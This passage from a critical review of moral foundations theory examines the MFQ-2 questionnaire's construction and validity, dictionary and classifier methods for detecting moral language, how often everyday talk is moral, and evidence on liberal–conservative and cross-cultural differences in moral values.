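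Individual items caused problems too. Translators in Iran struggled with "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural". Another purity item asked whether it mattered that someone had acted in a way God would approve of. An atheist would find it hard to answer yes, even if she felt strongly about degradation. Crone and Laham (2023) studied Christians and nonreligious people in four samples totaling 8,005 and found measurement problems with the purity scale (*Clarifying Measurement Issues With the Purity Subscale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*). Atari and colleagues concede that the item about God partly measured religious identity.

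### From 116 statements to 36

Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, instead of revising the old one. They dropped the relevance part because it had lowered reliability and confused some researchers. They also replaced the agree-disagree scale with one from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). Since the theory treats moral judgment as fast and emotional, they included many statements about feelings, such as "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country".

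The team started with 116 statements and cut them down over the three rounds of Study 1, which included 3,360 people in five populations. In the first round, 840 Americans and Indians rated all the statements, and the team kept 90. The second round added Iran, where the MFQ-1 had done particularly badly, and left 71 statements. The team had planned to recruit 200 Iranians but stopped at 100 because economic sanctions prevented them from paying participants. For the third round, they chose three culturally distant countries, the United States, Ecuador and China, and recruited samples that matched each country's population by age, gender and education. They ended with 50 statements.

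In Study 2, 3,902 people in 19 further populations rated those 50 statements in their local languages. Atari and colleagues discarded 14 that were tied to more than one foundation. The remaining 36 measure care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, with six items for each. Average reliability (omega) ranged from .82 for purity to .90 for care. The lowest reliability in any country was .73, for purity in Japan, so every scale met the threshold that the MFQ-1 had often missed.

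The evidence on fit is more mixed. Atari and colleagues first used a flexible factor analysis that lets every item relate to every foundation, and got an excellent CFI of .979 and RMSEA of .024. When they fitted a stricter model across the 19 populations, the figures were .896 and .052. That CFI is well below the .95 cut-off, though they describe this fit as good too.

Study 2 also tested the decision to split fairness into equality (valuing equal shares) and proportionality (valuing reward for effort). The two scores should have a strong positive correlation if they measure a single concern, and a strong negative one if they measure opposites. The average correlation was .21, which means that the scores share only about 4 percent of their variation. It ranged from -.04 in Belgium, where the two concerns were essentially unrelated, to .47 in the United Arab Emirates, where they were moderately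 related but still distinct.

Study 3 compared the new questionnaire (MFQ-2) with the old one (MFQ-1) and with other psychological scales. The 1,410 participants came from the United States, India and Canada, but more than four-fifths were American. Atari and colleagues had registered 18 predictions in advance, for example that people who scored high on care would show more empathic concern, and the results supported 17 of them. Across 30 outcomes, the MFQ-2 explained an average of 37 percent of the variation between people, a useful but modest gain over the MFQ-1's 30 percent.

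The same data bear on Iyer's doubt about whether loyalty and authority are worth separating. People's MFQ-2 loyalty scores correlated almost as strongly with their MFQ-1 authority scores (.67) as with their MFQ-1 loyalty scores (.70). At least in this mostly American sample, the questionnaires barely distinguish the two foundations. MFQ-1 fairness correlated only .33 with MFQ-2 equality and .20 with proportionality, so older findings about "fairness" may not hold for either of the foundations that replaced it.

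### What the surviving items leave out

A statement that everyone accepts doesn't help tell people apart, so test developers tend to remove it. One of the original equality items was "I believe everyone should have equal opportunities in life". Americans gave it an average of 4.30 out of 5 and Indians 4.26. Atari and colleagues later dropped it when they cut items based on the spread of answers, wording, overlap with other items, and agreement among the researchers. Whichever criterion led them to drop this item, selecting items partly by the spread of answers favors the parts of a value that people dispute over the parts they share.

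All six retained equality items are about money, rewards or resources. None mentions equal treatment by a court or an equal vote, although Atari and colleagues define the foundation as covering both equal treatment and equal outcomes. Some items also mix a value with a prediction. For example, respondents rate how well they are described by the claim that society would have fewer problems if people had the same income. Someone could value equality highly and still think that claim is false.

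Purity has narrowed in a similar way. The two items most strongly tied to it are about the value of chastity and of virginity before marriage, with loadings (the strength of the tie between an item and its factor) of .84 and .79. The item about treating the body like a temple loaded only .21 on purity and was more closely tied to authority. A high purity score on the MFQ-2 therefore reflects someone's views on sex more than their views on food, ritual or the sacred.

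### Independent tests of the MFQ-2

Researchers outside the original team have mostly confirmed the six factors. Wild and colleagues report that a Turkish analysis supported them, as did a 2023 study by Zakharin and Bates with British and American participants. But Zakharin and Bates found that loyalty split into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation. This fits the earlier results of Study 2, where the three loyalty items about one's country loaded between .70 and .83, while those about a sports team and a community loaded between .10 and .37. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a published protocol for a German version, with a target of about 1,200 participants.

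The MFQ-2 was much less reliable in a Ghanaian sample than in the original studies. Wild and colleagues re-analyzed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at one university, who had completed the questionnaire on paper, in English, in 2022. The six-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of .980 and an RMSEA of .043, but reliability was .74 for care, .65 for proportionality and only .55 for purity. Wild and colleagues suggest that the foundations may exist in Ghana without these items capturing them properly.

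A single-factor model also fit surprisingly well in Ghana, with a CFI of .956, which passes the cut-off, and an RMSEA of .062, which just misses it. The six-factor model fits clearly better, but a reader who saw only the single-factor figures might conclude that one general moral concern explains the answers nearly well enough. In a model that grouped the six foundations into individualizing and binding ones, the two groups correlated at .97, so they were practically the same.

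Response bias could produce such results, because all 36 items in the MFQ-2 are forward-keyed, so a habit of giving high answers raises every score and makes separate concerns look like one. The Ghanaian students' averages were high for care (4.20), loyalty (4.30) and authority (4.31), but only 3.28 for equality, so they were not simply marking 5 for everything. They may really hold a morality in which caring for people and respecting elders belong together, as Wild and colleagues' account of the ethics of the Akan, Ghana's largest ethnic group, would suggest. Without reverse-keyed items, it is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from response bias.

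### Judging an act instead of a principle

Researchers can also describe an act and ask people how wrong it is. In 2015 Clifford and three colleagues published the moral foundations vignettes, a standardized set of short descriptions of acts, each act meant to violate one foundation. As invented examples, a loyalty vignette might describe a man who cheers for the team playing against his own country, and an authority vignette might describe a girl who tells her grandfather to shut up.

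Nora scored only 2.0 on authority. When she reads a statement about respect for authority, she perhaps thinks of policemen and politicians and marks it low. Yet she may be shocked by the girl who insults her grandfather, and her rating of that act would show a sensitivity to disrespect that she does not recognize in herself or does not want to endorse as a principle. Conversely, a man may firmly agree that people should be loyal to their country and see nothing wrong with cheering for the other team.

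Vignettes also give every respondent the same case. With a general statement, people have to imagine their own, so two people who agree that loyalty matters may still disagree about what it requires, as Baldwin and colleagues' American and Japanese participants did. If moral judgment starts with a quick intuition, a specific act is also a better prompt than an abstract statement, because intuitions are reactions to particular things.

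The disadvantage is that the researcher decides in advance which foundation an act violates, but respondents, like the witnesses to the burning flag, may react to a different one. Nora might condemn the girl because the old man's feelings are hurt, in which case her rating reflects care. Concrete acts may also mean little to some respondents, as cheering for the wrong team does to people who don't follow sport. Response bias is also possible. Someone who rates every act as terribly wrong will score high on every foundation, unless the researcher includes some acts that are odd but innocent.

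Neither kind of question measures what people do. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* used the MFQ-1 in two of its studies to measure general values and found that they predicted everyday moral behavior poorly. Vignettes are more specific and might predict behavior better, but they are usually about somebody else's conduct, so Nora can sincerely condemn the girl and still be short with her own grandfather.

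## Which values do people bring up in everyday life?

To learn which values people invoke without a questionnaire or vignette to prompt them, psychologists have to collect samples of everyday speech or writing. They then decide whether each remark concerns morality and, if so, which foundation it invokes. Researchers can classify a few thousand remarks by hand, but they usually use software for larger collections.

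### Counting words and training classifiers

The oldest tool is the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), which Graham, Haidt and a colleague first used to compare the sermons of liberal and conservative preachers. It sorts nearly 600 words by foundation. A program counts how many times each foundation's words appear in a text. For example, "fair" and "justice" count toward fairness, while "peace", "security" and "compassion" count toward care.

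Suppose someone writes on a postcard, "We had fair weather, but airport security was slow and the flies gave us no peace." The program finds one fairness word and two care words among the sixteen, although nothing in the sentence is about morality. It doesn't distinguish fair weather from a fair trial, and it counts "no peace" the same as "peace". It also misses moral remarks made in ordinary words, such as when the brother who took the phone accuses his sister of betrayal by asking, "You told them it was me?"

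Later dictionaries are larger. The MFD 2.0 has over 2,000 terms, drawn from experts' lists and from similar terms found by a computer model of word meanings. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral text, reports that more than 500 people marked moral content in about 1,000 news articles for the extended dictionary, the eMFD. Each of the eMFD's 3,270 words has a weight between 0 and 1 for every foundation. If people looking for care highlighted a word 30 of the 100 times they saw it, its care weight is 0.3.

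The dictionaries share few words. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* that the MFD and the MFD 2.0 have only 281 words in common, less than half of the older list. About nine in ten eMFD words appear in neither. The MFD 2.0 counts "father" toward authority and "mother" toward care, so a post that merely mentions lunch with one's mother and father would appear to invoke both foundations.

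Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have labeled, on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. Because it takes the whole sentence into account, it may be able to tell whether a word like "fair" refers to weather or to justice. It outperformed the existing methods, including dictionaries.

A classifier can only be as good as its labels, and people often disagree about them. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report agreement scores of .33 to .44 for the foundations in a set of news passages. At those scores, two annotators agreed on whether a foundation was present about 67 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found less agreement on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness. Skorski and Landowska's figures show the same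 pattern for tweets but the reverse for Reddit comments, perhaps because loyalty, authority and purity came up so rarely there that annotators mostly agreed they were absent.

### How much of everyday life is moral?

*Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada by smartphone. For three days, each participant received five signals a day at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. They reported whether, in the past hour, they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. If so, they described it in their own words. The question prompted them to think about morality but did not suggest any particular value. Of 13,240 reports, 28.9 percent mentioned a moral or immoral event.

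Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) found much less moral content when they studied recordings of daily life for *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. An app carried by 542 Americans recorded brief snippets of sound through the day. Trained assistants read all 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7 percent. Most of the moral content fitted one of the five original foundations, and the rest used only general terms such as "right" and "wrong". A classifier found moral content in 2.2 percent of 111,886 Facebook posts. Yet when the team asked 581 other Americans how much of their own talk touched on morality, the average estimate was 21.5 percent.

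Atari and colleagues suggest that people overestimate because moral moments come to mind easily and because people like to present themselves as moral. This is plausible, but the figures also measure different things. A ten-minute conversation with one reproach counts as touching on morality, but if a researcher cuts it into thirty twenty-second snippets, only one of them does. Hofmann's participants reported on a whole hour and could include things they had seen or heard about but not discussed. So 28.9, 21.5 and 4.7 percent could all be roughly right.

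The coders may also have missed some moral talk. *Conversation Analysis and genre theory* counts gossip, complaints and reproaches as moral communication, whatever words the speakers use. "You've been on the phone all evening" is a reproach, but someone who reads only that line may take it for a remark about a phone. Skorski and Landowska estimate that the average annotator missed 53 percent of the moral content in their collections, which did not include recorded speech.

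The same study found that language models, AI systems trained to generate text, missed only 19 percent of moral content. But they also identified a foundation in 16 percent of cases where there was none, compared with 10 percent for people. If 50 of 1,000 snippets were moral, a model with those error rates would find about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 150 others. By contrast, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models missed much more moral content than specially trained classifiers did. No tool can yet reliably measure how much of everyday talk is moral, though the share in recorded snippets is probably small.

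### Which foundations are common and which are rare?

Hofmann and colleagues sorted the events that their participants described into eight categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Concern | Share of events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 50.6% | A stranger helps push a stalled car |
| Fairness | 13.9% | A man jumps the line at a bakery |
| Honesty | 12.8% | A woman lies about why she is late |
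| Authority | 5.6% | A pupil swears at a teacher |
| Purity | 5.2% | A tourist spits on a temple floor |
| Loyalty | 4.8% | A player leaves his local team for its rival |
| Self-discipline | 3.8% | A man on a diet eats a whole cake |
| Liberty | 3.3% | A manager forbids staff to talk at lunch |

Care was also the most common foundation in the recorded speech, but on Facebook fairness came first, with 47.5 percent of the moral content, ahead of care with 31.4 percent. The setting probably explains much of this difference. In the recordings, coders labeled "I love you too sweet pea" as care, and people say this at home many times a day. A Facebook post addresses a larger audience, and one participant used Facebook to wish for a world with "justice for all". The audience can also matter within a single website. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) describes a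 study in which right-leaning Reddit users moralized their political views more when they were among allies.

Purity came up more often than fairness in the recordings, which is unexpected for an American sample. Atari and colleagues attribute this largely to one group of participants, who wore the recorder before and after a meditation course. The coding may also have contributed, because coders counted remarks like "Ew. That looks disgusting" as violations of purity. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* had the same problem with conversations between children and their caretakers, where the sentences classed under purity were mainly about physical dirt.

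Loyalty, authority and purity together made up less than a sixth of the events in the phone survey. This doesn't mean that these values are weak, because people have many chances to help somebody in an ordinary week and very few to betray their country. A person could care intensely about loyalty and have nothing to report. Hofmann's participants all lived in North America, and Atari's in the United States. Researchers who recorded conversations in Bhubaneswar, the temple town where Shweder worked, might well hear about purity and duty every day.

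### What the list leaves out

The five original foundations covered 80.1 percent of the events in the phone survey. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it may appear, because care alone accounts for well over half of the 80.1 percent, and someone who thinks all morality is about harm would also expect care to dominate. *Some good news about everyday moral life*, a post from YourMorals.org, where many people have taken the theory's questionnaires, was therefore too generous in calling the result "resounding support" for the theory. Honesty came up more often than authority and purity combined, and the five foundations covered only 73.5 percent of immoral acts.

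Hofmann and colleagues took liberty from Haidt's later proposal and added honesty and self-discipline because their participants kept describing events that fitted nowhere else. According to the YourMorals.org post, its researchers had already spent more than a year discussing whether to add the same three concerns. None of them is in the MFQ-2, which appeared nine years later. The theorists can fairly reply that frequency is not one of their criteria for a foundation. They might also argue that lying is a kind of cheating and so belongs under fairness. But a man who lies to his wife about having quit smoking cheats her of something only if he owes her the truth, and that explanation already relies on honesty as a value.

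In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) began with people's dilemmas, whereas all these earlier studies began with the theory's categories and looked for what they missed. The researchers collected 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. They read about 500 posts and identified 29 types of dilemma. More than 1,200 participants then labeled 5,090 posts by type, and a classifier trained on those labels labeled the rest. A post could contain several types.

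The most common type, in 44.2 percent of posts, was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Failing to do what the other person expected appeared in 24.0 percent. For example, one writer had taken other people's clothes out of the washing machine and not hung them up. Yudkin and colleagues argue that such cases are about what people in a household owe each other and have little to do with loyalty in the theory's sense, since nobody has switched sides. Rudeness appeared in 21.2 percent of posts, telling a hurtful truth in 14.3 percent and broken promises in 9.0 percent.

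The 44.2 percent figure calls for caution because the category shows that someone in a relationship objects to an act, but not why. It would include a husband spending the couple's savings on a motorbike, although his wife's complaint may well be that he was unfair. Yudkin's catalog therefore lists types of situations, and a single type might involve several foundations.

Yudkin and colleagues compared the two schemes by scoring each post with the eMFD. Disputes about dividing resources correlated .29 with fairness words. Lies, betrayed secrets and unmet expectations in relationships correlated below .1 with every foundation, and the researchers conclude that moral foundations do not capture the full variety of everyday moral experience. This test is weak support for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Even failing to prevent harm, which plainly belongs under care, correlated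 only .17 with care words, so a low correlation may just reflect a poor dictionary. The washing machine case is more persuasive because it is hard to name the foundation it violates.

The forum shapes the results in other ways. Its question prompts people to write about their own conduct when they are unsure of it, and people who have done something clearly wrong, such as robbing a shop, have no need to ask. The forum's name may also draw attention to bad manners, and Reddit users are young. Yudkin and colleagues therefore asked 510 people, in a sample matched to the US population, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The types that were common on the forum were mostly common in this sample too (a correlation of .73), although unintended harm now ranked first. Obligations in relationships still ranked near the top, so their prominence is not just a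 result of using the forum.

Readers judged some less common dilemmas more harshly than the most common ones. They condemned the writer in about 45 percent of cases of cheating and 43 percent of deliberate deceptions, compared with 39 percent of intentional harms and only 24 percent of failures to do what someone expected. These figures make it harder to defend leaving honesty off the list of foundations, though they don't show that people think lying is worse than hurting someone, because the worst harms are never posted on the forum.

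### Endorsed but seldom invoked

The 2021 study of Facebook posts and MFQ-1 scores, *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, also tested how well the dictionaries predicted those scores. Counts of MFD words explained 0.3 percent of the variation in fairness scores, 1.0 percent for care and 2.2 percent for purity. The MFD 2.0 explained 10.0 percent for purity but only 0.6 percent for fairness. The best predictions came from a method that used everything people wrote, not just moral words. The subjects people chose predicted their scores better than their moral vocabulary did. For example, people who scored high on purity tended to share religious and spiritual content.

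Part of the gap arises because there was little moral language to count. Participants had written an average of 40 posts each. Atari and colleagues found that 2.2 percent of posts in the same pool of users were moral, which would mean less than one moral post per participant on average.

Fairness was the hardest score to predict, even though it was the most common moral subject in the posts. Besides the fairness scale's low reliability, the reason may be that most people endorse fairness strongly, and that those who write about it differ from others mainly in how much they like to argue in public.

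## Do liberals and conservatives draw on different values?

In 2007, Haidt and Graham proposed that American liberals build their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives build theirs on all five original foundations. If so, they wrote, justice would make up half of the moral world for liberals and a fifth for conservatives. The proposal became one of the theory's best-known claims, often shortened to "conservatives have more moral foundations than liberals."

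Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) tested the proposal in four ways in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*. They first asked 1,613 visitors to a research website how relevant 15 considerations were to deciding whether something was right or wrong. Liberals rated care and fairness as more relevant than conservatives did, and loyalty, authority and purity as less relevant. But people of all political views rated care and fairness as very relevant, and even liberals did not, on average, rate the other three as irrelevant. After controlling for age, gender, education and income, the standardized coefficients linking politics to the five foundations averaged .25. If that figure is treated as a correlation, politics accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in answers.

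Next, they asked 2,212 Americans how much they agreed with moral statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". The gaps between liberals and conservatives were wider this time. Conservatives agreed more with statements about loyalty (a coefficient of .67), authority (.62) and purity (.57), and less with statements about fairness (-.43) and care (-.32).

Some of the extra width probably comes from the statements themselves. Graham and colleagues avoided items with an obvious connection to party politics in the relevance ratings, but they were less careful with the agreement statements. One fairness statement was about violating rights in the fight against terrorism, and one purity statement was that the government should help people avoid sin. Respondents could answer both based on their views on policy. The four loyalty statements also had a reliability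 of only .24. One was about whether respondents would turn in a brother who had committed murder, and another was about whether the government should help its own people at other nations' expense. People's answers to such different questions may not be closely related.

The same participants took a timed sorting task that measures how closely people associate themselves with liberals or conservatives. The results predicted their moral judgments even after the researchers controlled for what participants called themselves. The pattern therefore does not depend only on how people understand the word "liberal".

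In the third study, 8,193 people said how much money they would need to do various things in secret, such as kick a dog in the head, curse their parents to their face or sign a paper selling their soul. The answers ranged from "I'd do it for free" to "never for any amount of money". Conservatives wanted much more money than liberals to violate loyalty, authority or purity. But once the researchers adjusted for religious attendance and other differences, conservatives were also slightly more reluctant to violate care and fairness, contrary to the prediction.

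Graham and colleagues suggested that conservatives dislike breaking any moral rule for money, which would have raised their scores on all five foundations. This is plausible, but the same dislike would also have widened the gaps on loyalty, authority and purity, so the explanation weakens the support that those results give the theory. Libertarians were more willing than liberals or conservatives to violate each foundation for money.

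### Sermons and speeches

The first three studies measured which values people endorse. To find out which values people invoke, Graham and colleagues first tried speeches from the Republican and Democratic conventions, but gave these up because they contained so many policy proposals and appeals to the political center. They instead collected 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative.

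A program counted the words for each foundation, using the first version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The researchers then picked the 23 words and word stems whose frequency differed most between the two churches. Raters who did not know where a passage came from read these words in context. They scored each use 1 if the speaker supported the foundation, -1 if the speaker rejected it, and 0 if the use was unclear or irrelevant.

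| Foundation | Share of words, Unitarian | Share of words, Baptist | Rating in context, Unitarian | Rating in context, Baptist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44% | 0.26% | .54 | -.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22% | 0.10% | .94 | .33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52% | 0.22% | .26 | .44 |
| Authority | 0.46% | 0.98% | .22 | .78 |
| Purity | 0.25% | 0.64% | .54 | .74 |

The word counts fitted the prediction for every foundation except loyalty, where Unitarians used more than twice as many loyalty words as Baptists. The raters read the passages and found that Unitarians often used these words to question group solidarity or praise individual independence. With that correction, the results matched the prediction for all five foundations.

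Reading the words in context was sensible, but the ratings rest on very few words. The care ratings come from "war" and words beginning with "violen". Baptists said "war" only 18 times and usually meant a war between heaven and hell, while most of the 78 Unitarian uses were about Iraq. The purity words were "holy", "sin", "sins" and "sinner", and the authority words included "father". A Baptist preacher needs these words to talk about God, whatever his politics. The comparison therefore can't separate political differences from theological ones.

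Comparing two denominations is also a poor way to compare liberals and conservatives. *Natural Language Analyses Reveal Religious Niches in 24,479 American Sermons* (2025) covered 4,925 churches in six denominations, and most of the variation was between individual churches rather than denominations.

In 2020, the psychologist Jeremy Frimer tried to replicate the difference in language between liberals and conservatives. According to Wang and Inbar's summary, the links between ideology and moral language in State of the Union addresses, speeches in Congress and party platforms were inconsistent and depended on which dictionary he used.

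Wang and Inbar analyzed 687,360 tweets by members of Congress and more than 2.6 million congressional speeches. Dolan (2021) reports in *Members of Congress with less political power make greater use of moral language* that Wang and Inbar found that politicians moralize more when they have less power. A difference between the parties at any one time may therefore partly reflect which of them is in power.

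The language of presidential primaries fits the theory better. *Mapping moral language on US presidential primary campaigns reveals rhetorical networks* compared the moral words that 39 candidates used on Twitter in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. PsyPost's *Fascinating study reveals how Trump's moral rhetoric diverges from common Republican language* reports that Democrats favored words about care and fairness, and Republicans favored words about loyalty, authority and purity. Primary candidates mostly address their own party, as preachers address their own congregation, so the difference may appear mainly when speakers talk to people who already agree with them.

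Some of the inconsistency comes from the measurement tools. *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (Stecker and Hopp, 2025) compared six methods of measuring moral language on 810 manifestos from 29 countries. Apart from the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) and its direct extension, the MFD 2.0, the methods barely agreed on which manifestos invoked which foundation.

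They then tested whether experts' ratings of parties, on a scale from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist, predicted the moral language in 92 of the parties' manifestos. Two of the methods showed almost no relationship. Others showed one, but for some foundations, including fairness, their results conflicted on whether traditional parties used more of the language or less. A researcher could confirm or reject the theory's prediction by choosing a different method.

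The evidence that liberals and conservatives invoke different values is therefore weak, and much weaker than the evidence that they endorse different ones.

### Larger samples and other countries

A 2021 meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues pooled 89 samples with 226,674 participants, who had all taken a version of the MFQ-1. Castilla-Estévez (2026) summarizes the results in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*. The meta-analysis confirmed the direction of all the differences. Liberals scored higher on care and fairness, and conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity. But the correlations looked inflated among visitors to YourMorals.org, the site that supplied the participants for the money study. People who seek out a morality questionnaire may have unusually consistent political views.

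The size of the correlations also depended on how researchers asked about politics. The binding foundations correlated more strongly with social conservatism than with economic conservatism, so a voter who wants lower taxes but doesn't object to gay marriage may not fit the theory's description of a conservative. Care was more closely related to politics when people placed themselves on a scale from "left" to "right", while purity was more closely related when the scale ran from "liberal" to "conservative".

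An answer of "very liberal" can mean different things in different countries. Castilla-Estévez points out that parties in much of continental Europe divided over Marxism and the church, that politics in Israel and many Muslim countries often centers on religion, and that a central question in Taiwan is how to deal with China. Graham and colleagues had found the same differences between liberals and conservatives in the United States, the United Kingdom and a mixed group from other countries, but all these participants had chosen to visit an American research website.

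Castilla-Estévez therefore pooled 46 studies with 96,851 participants from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan, excluding the United States. On average, the correlations were about as large as those in the earlier meta-analysis, but they were larger in individualistic societies than in traditional, group-oriented ones. Kivikangas and colleagues had also found bigger political differences in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries they compared.

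Politics and the moral foundations are associated in many countries, but the strong association found in the United States is a poor guide to the rest of the world. One possible reason is that where nearly everyone honors elders and religious rules, left and right disagree less about authority and purity. They may disagree about land or wages instead.

### What changed when fairness split

The MFQ-2 changed the picture by replacing fairness with equality and proportionality. Atari and colleagues report these coefficients for conservatism, where a negative number means that people with higher scores were more liberal:

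| Foundation | Coefficient for conservatism |
|---|---|
| Equality | -0.57 |
| Care | -0.25 |
| Proportionality | 0.30 |
| Loyalty | 0.24 |
| Authority | 0.55 |
| Purity | 0.13 |

Liberals and conservatives lean toward different values among the two that the older questionnaire combined into a single fairness foundation, which supports Iyer's complaint about its fairness items.

Equality and authority have the largest coefficients. The coefficients for loyalty and purity are much smaller, although purity is prominent in popular accounts of the American culture war. The political divide in these data is therefore more about equality and rank than about individuals versus groups. This fits an older view in political psychology, which Graham and colleagues cite, that the two core features of conservatism are acceptance of inequality and resistance to change.

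### Do moral foundations produce political views?

Haidt and his colleagues usually argue that people's moral intuitions make some political ideas more appealing to them than others. But a correlation between foundations and politics is equally compatible with politics shaping moral intuitions. For example, a student who joins a conservative party because she likes its tax policy may, after three years of meetings, pick up the other members' respect for tradition and the armed forces. Her authority score would then have risen because of her politics. Graham and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that they could not tell which came first, or whether something else caused both.

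Twin research by Smith and colleagues (2017) counts against the view that moral foundations shape people's political views. They found that people's scores on the foundations are neither stable nor heritable. If so, the scores are unlikely to be the underlying source of political views, which often last for decades. Two years later, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith argued that people partly fit their moral foundations to their politics.

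A defender of the theory can reply that the questionnaire is too imprecise. Suppose that people's concern for fairness never changed, but the scale had a reliability of .64, as the MFQ-1's fairness scale did in Atari and colleagues' sample of Americans and Indians. People's scores on two occasions would correlate at only about .64, and a researcher might conclude that their concern for fairness was unstable. Noise also biases tests of which of two things comes first, because the one that researchers measure less accurately will seem to have less influence. This reply is reasonable and may explain the lack of evidence for the direction of influence the theory proposes, but it doesn't provide any such evidence.

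Another reply is that foundation scores contain information that political labels do not. Atari and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Koleva and others, in which MFQ-1 scores predicted people's positions on disputed issues even after controlling for ideology, religious attendance and interest in politics. But this doesn't show where the scores come from, since the student's new respect for the army might predict her view of military spending whatever the source of that respect.

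In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt (2018) tested whether liberals and conservatives weigh the foundations differently or just favor their own side. They randomly gave people either the original questionnaire or a version whose items named a liberal, conservative or moderate group. The gap between liberals and conservatives depended on which group the items named. For instance, liberals appear to endorse obeying liberal authorities more than conservatives do.

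This suggests that when an item mentions "authority" without saying whose, many respondents think of officers and priests, whom conservatives tend to like more than liberals do. Conservatives could also care more about authority in general. The foundations and people's politics probably influence each other, and nobody has yet shown that the foundations have the greater influence.

### Do conservatives have more foundations?

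Conservatives spread their concern more evenly than liberals across the original five foundations. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* reports average scores for 375 respondents on a scale from 0 to 5. Liberals scored 3.7 on the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) and 1.8 on the binding ones. Conservatives scored 3.2 and 2.9. If a score above 2.5 counts as accepting a foundation, the average liberal accepts only the individualizing foundations, while the average conservative accepts both kinds.

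Whether this means conservatives have more foundations depends on how the theorists divide values into foundations. Liberals average 2.56 and conservatives 3.02 across the two individualizing and three binding foundations. But suppose the theorists had merged loyalty and authority, which their questionnaires barely distinguish, and had split care into concern for people and concern for animals, and fairness into equality and rights. The list would then have four individualizing foundations and two binding ones. If each new foundation kept the average of the old ones, liberals would score 3.07 and conservatives 3.10, which is nearly equal, even though nobody's views would have changed.

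The choice of items within a foundation matters just as much. The theorists, quoted by Outside the Beltway, say they reworked fairness in 2011 to emphasize proportionality, which everyone endorses, instead of equality, which liberals favor. If a questionnaire measured fairness only as proportionality, liberals would lose their lead on one of their two foundations. On the MFQ-2, someone could say that conservatives lead on four foundations and liberals on two, but splitting equality again could change that count.

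Whether liberty looks like a liberal or a conservative concern also depends on the items chosen. Items about taxes or gun ownership would probably make it look conservative, and items about abortion or drug use liberal. Leaving out liberty items makes libertarians seem to have hardly any moral concerns, as in the money study. Graham and colleagues conceded in 2009 that some kinds of fairness may matter more to conservatives and some kinds of purity more to liberals. Asking about polluted rivers instead of chastity might well reveal a kind of purity that matters more to liberals.

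Liberals and conservatives can also look much more alike when they judge particular people. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) had 100 experts rate how 40 influential figures had affected each of the five foundations. They then asked 177 liberal and conservative American professors to judge the same figures, and found that both groups relied on shared foundations. Professors are not typical voters, but the result suggests that the gaps found in questionnaires may not appear in every moral judgment.

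Americans exaggerate the differences between liberals' and conservatives' values. In the 2009 agreement study, some participants also answered as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) compared these guesses with the real answers. People across the political spectrum knew which group cared more about each foundation, but they thought the groups were further apart than they were.

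## How much do the values people cite vary between cultures?

People who live in different countries and speak different languages might disagree about right and wrong much more than American liberals and conservatives do. Shweder and two colleagues examined this in a 1987 study that compared Bhubaneswar, an Indian temple town, with Hyde Park, the neighborhood around the University of Chicago. They described 39 cases to children and adults and asked whether anyone had done wrong.

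People in both places condemned a man who kicked a dog sleeping in the road and a father who broke a promise to his son. They disagreed about many other cases. Only the Hindus thought it wrong for a grown son to call his father by his first name. The Americans condemned a husband who beat his wife for going to the movies without telling him, while the Hindus tended to side with the husband.

They also disagreed about the son who ate chicken just after his father's death. Atari and colleagues explain that for Brahmins, members of the priestly caste, a son must not eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after the death, because both acts violate purity practices connected with the pollution of death. An American who has never heard of death pollution would see the chicken as an ordinary meal.

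### Class as well as country

Hyde Park is full of academics, so the 1987 study compared two levels of education as well as two cultures. In 1993 Haidt and the psychologists Silvia Koller and Maria Dias separated education from culture. They interviewed 360 adults and children of high and low social class in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Recife and Porto Alegre. The interviews used stories about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating the family dog after a car had killed it.

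Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, called them morally wrong. How much an act bothered people predicted their judgment better than whether they thought it was harmful. Haidt later wrote that social class had mattered more than city, and that educated people in the three cities resembled one another more than they resembled their poorer neighbors.

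A researcher who compared students in Philadelphia with laborers in Recife would have found a large difference that looked national but was mostly due to class. The same mistake is possible in any comparison of countries that does not match people by education.

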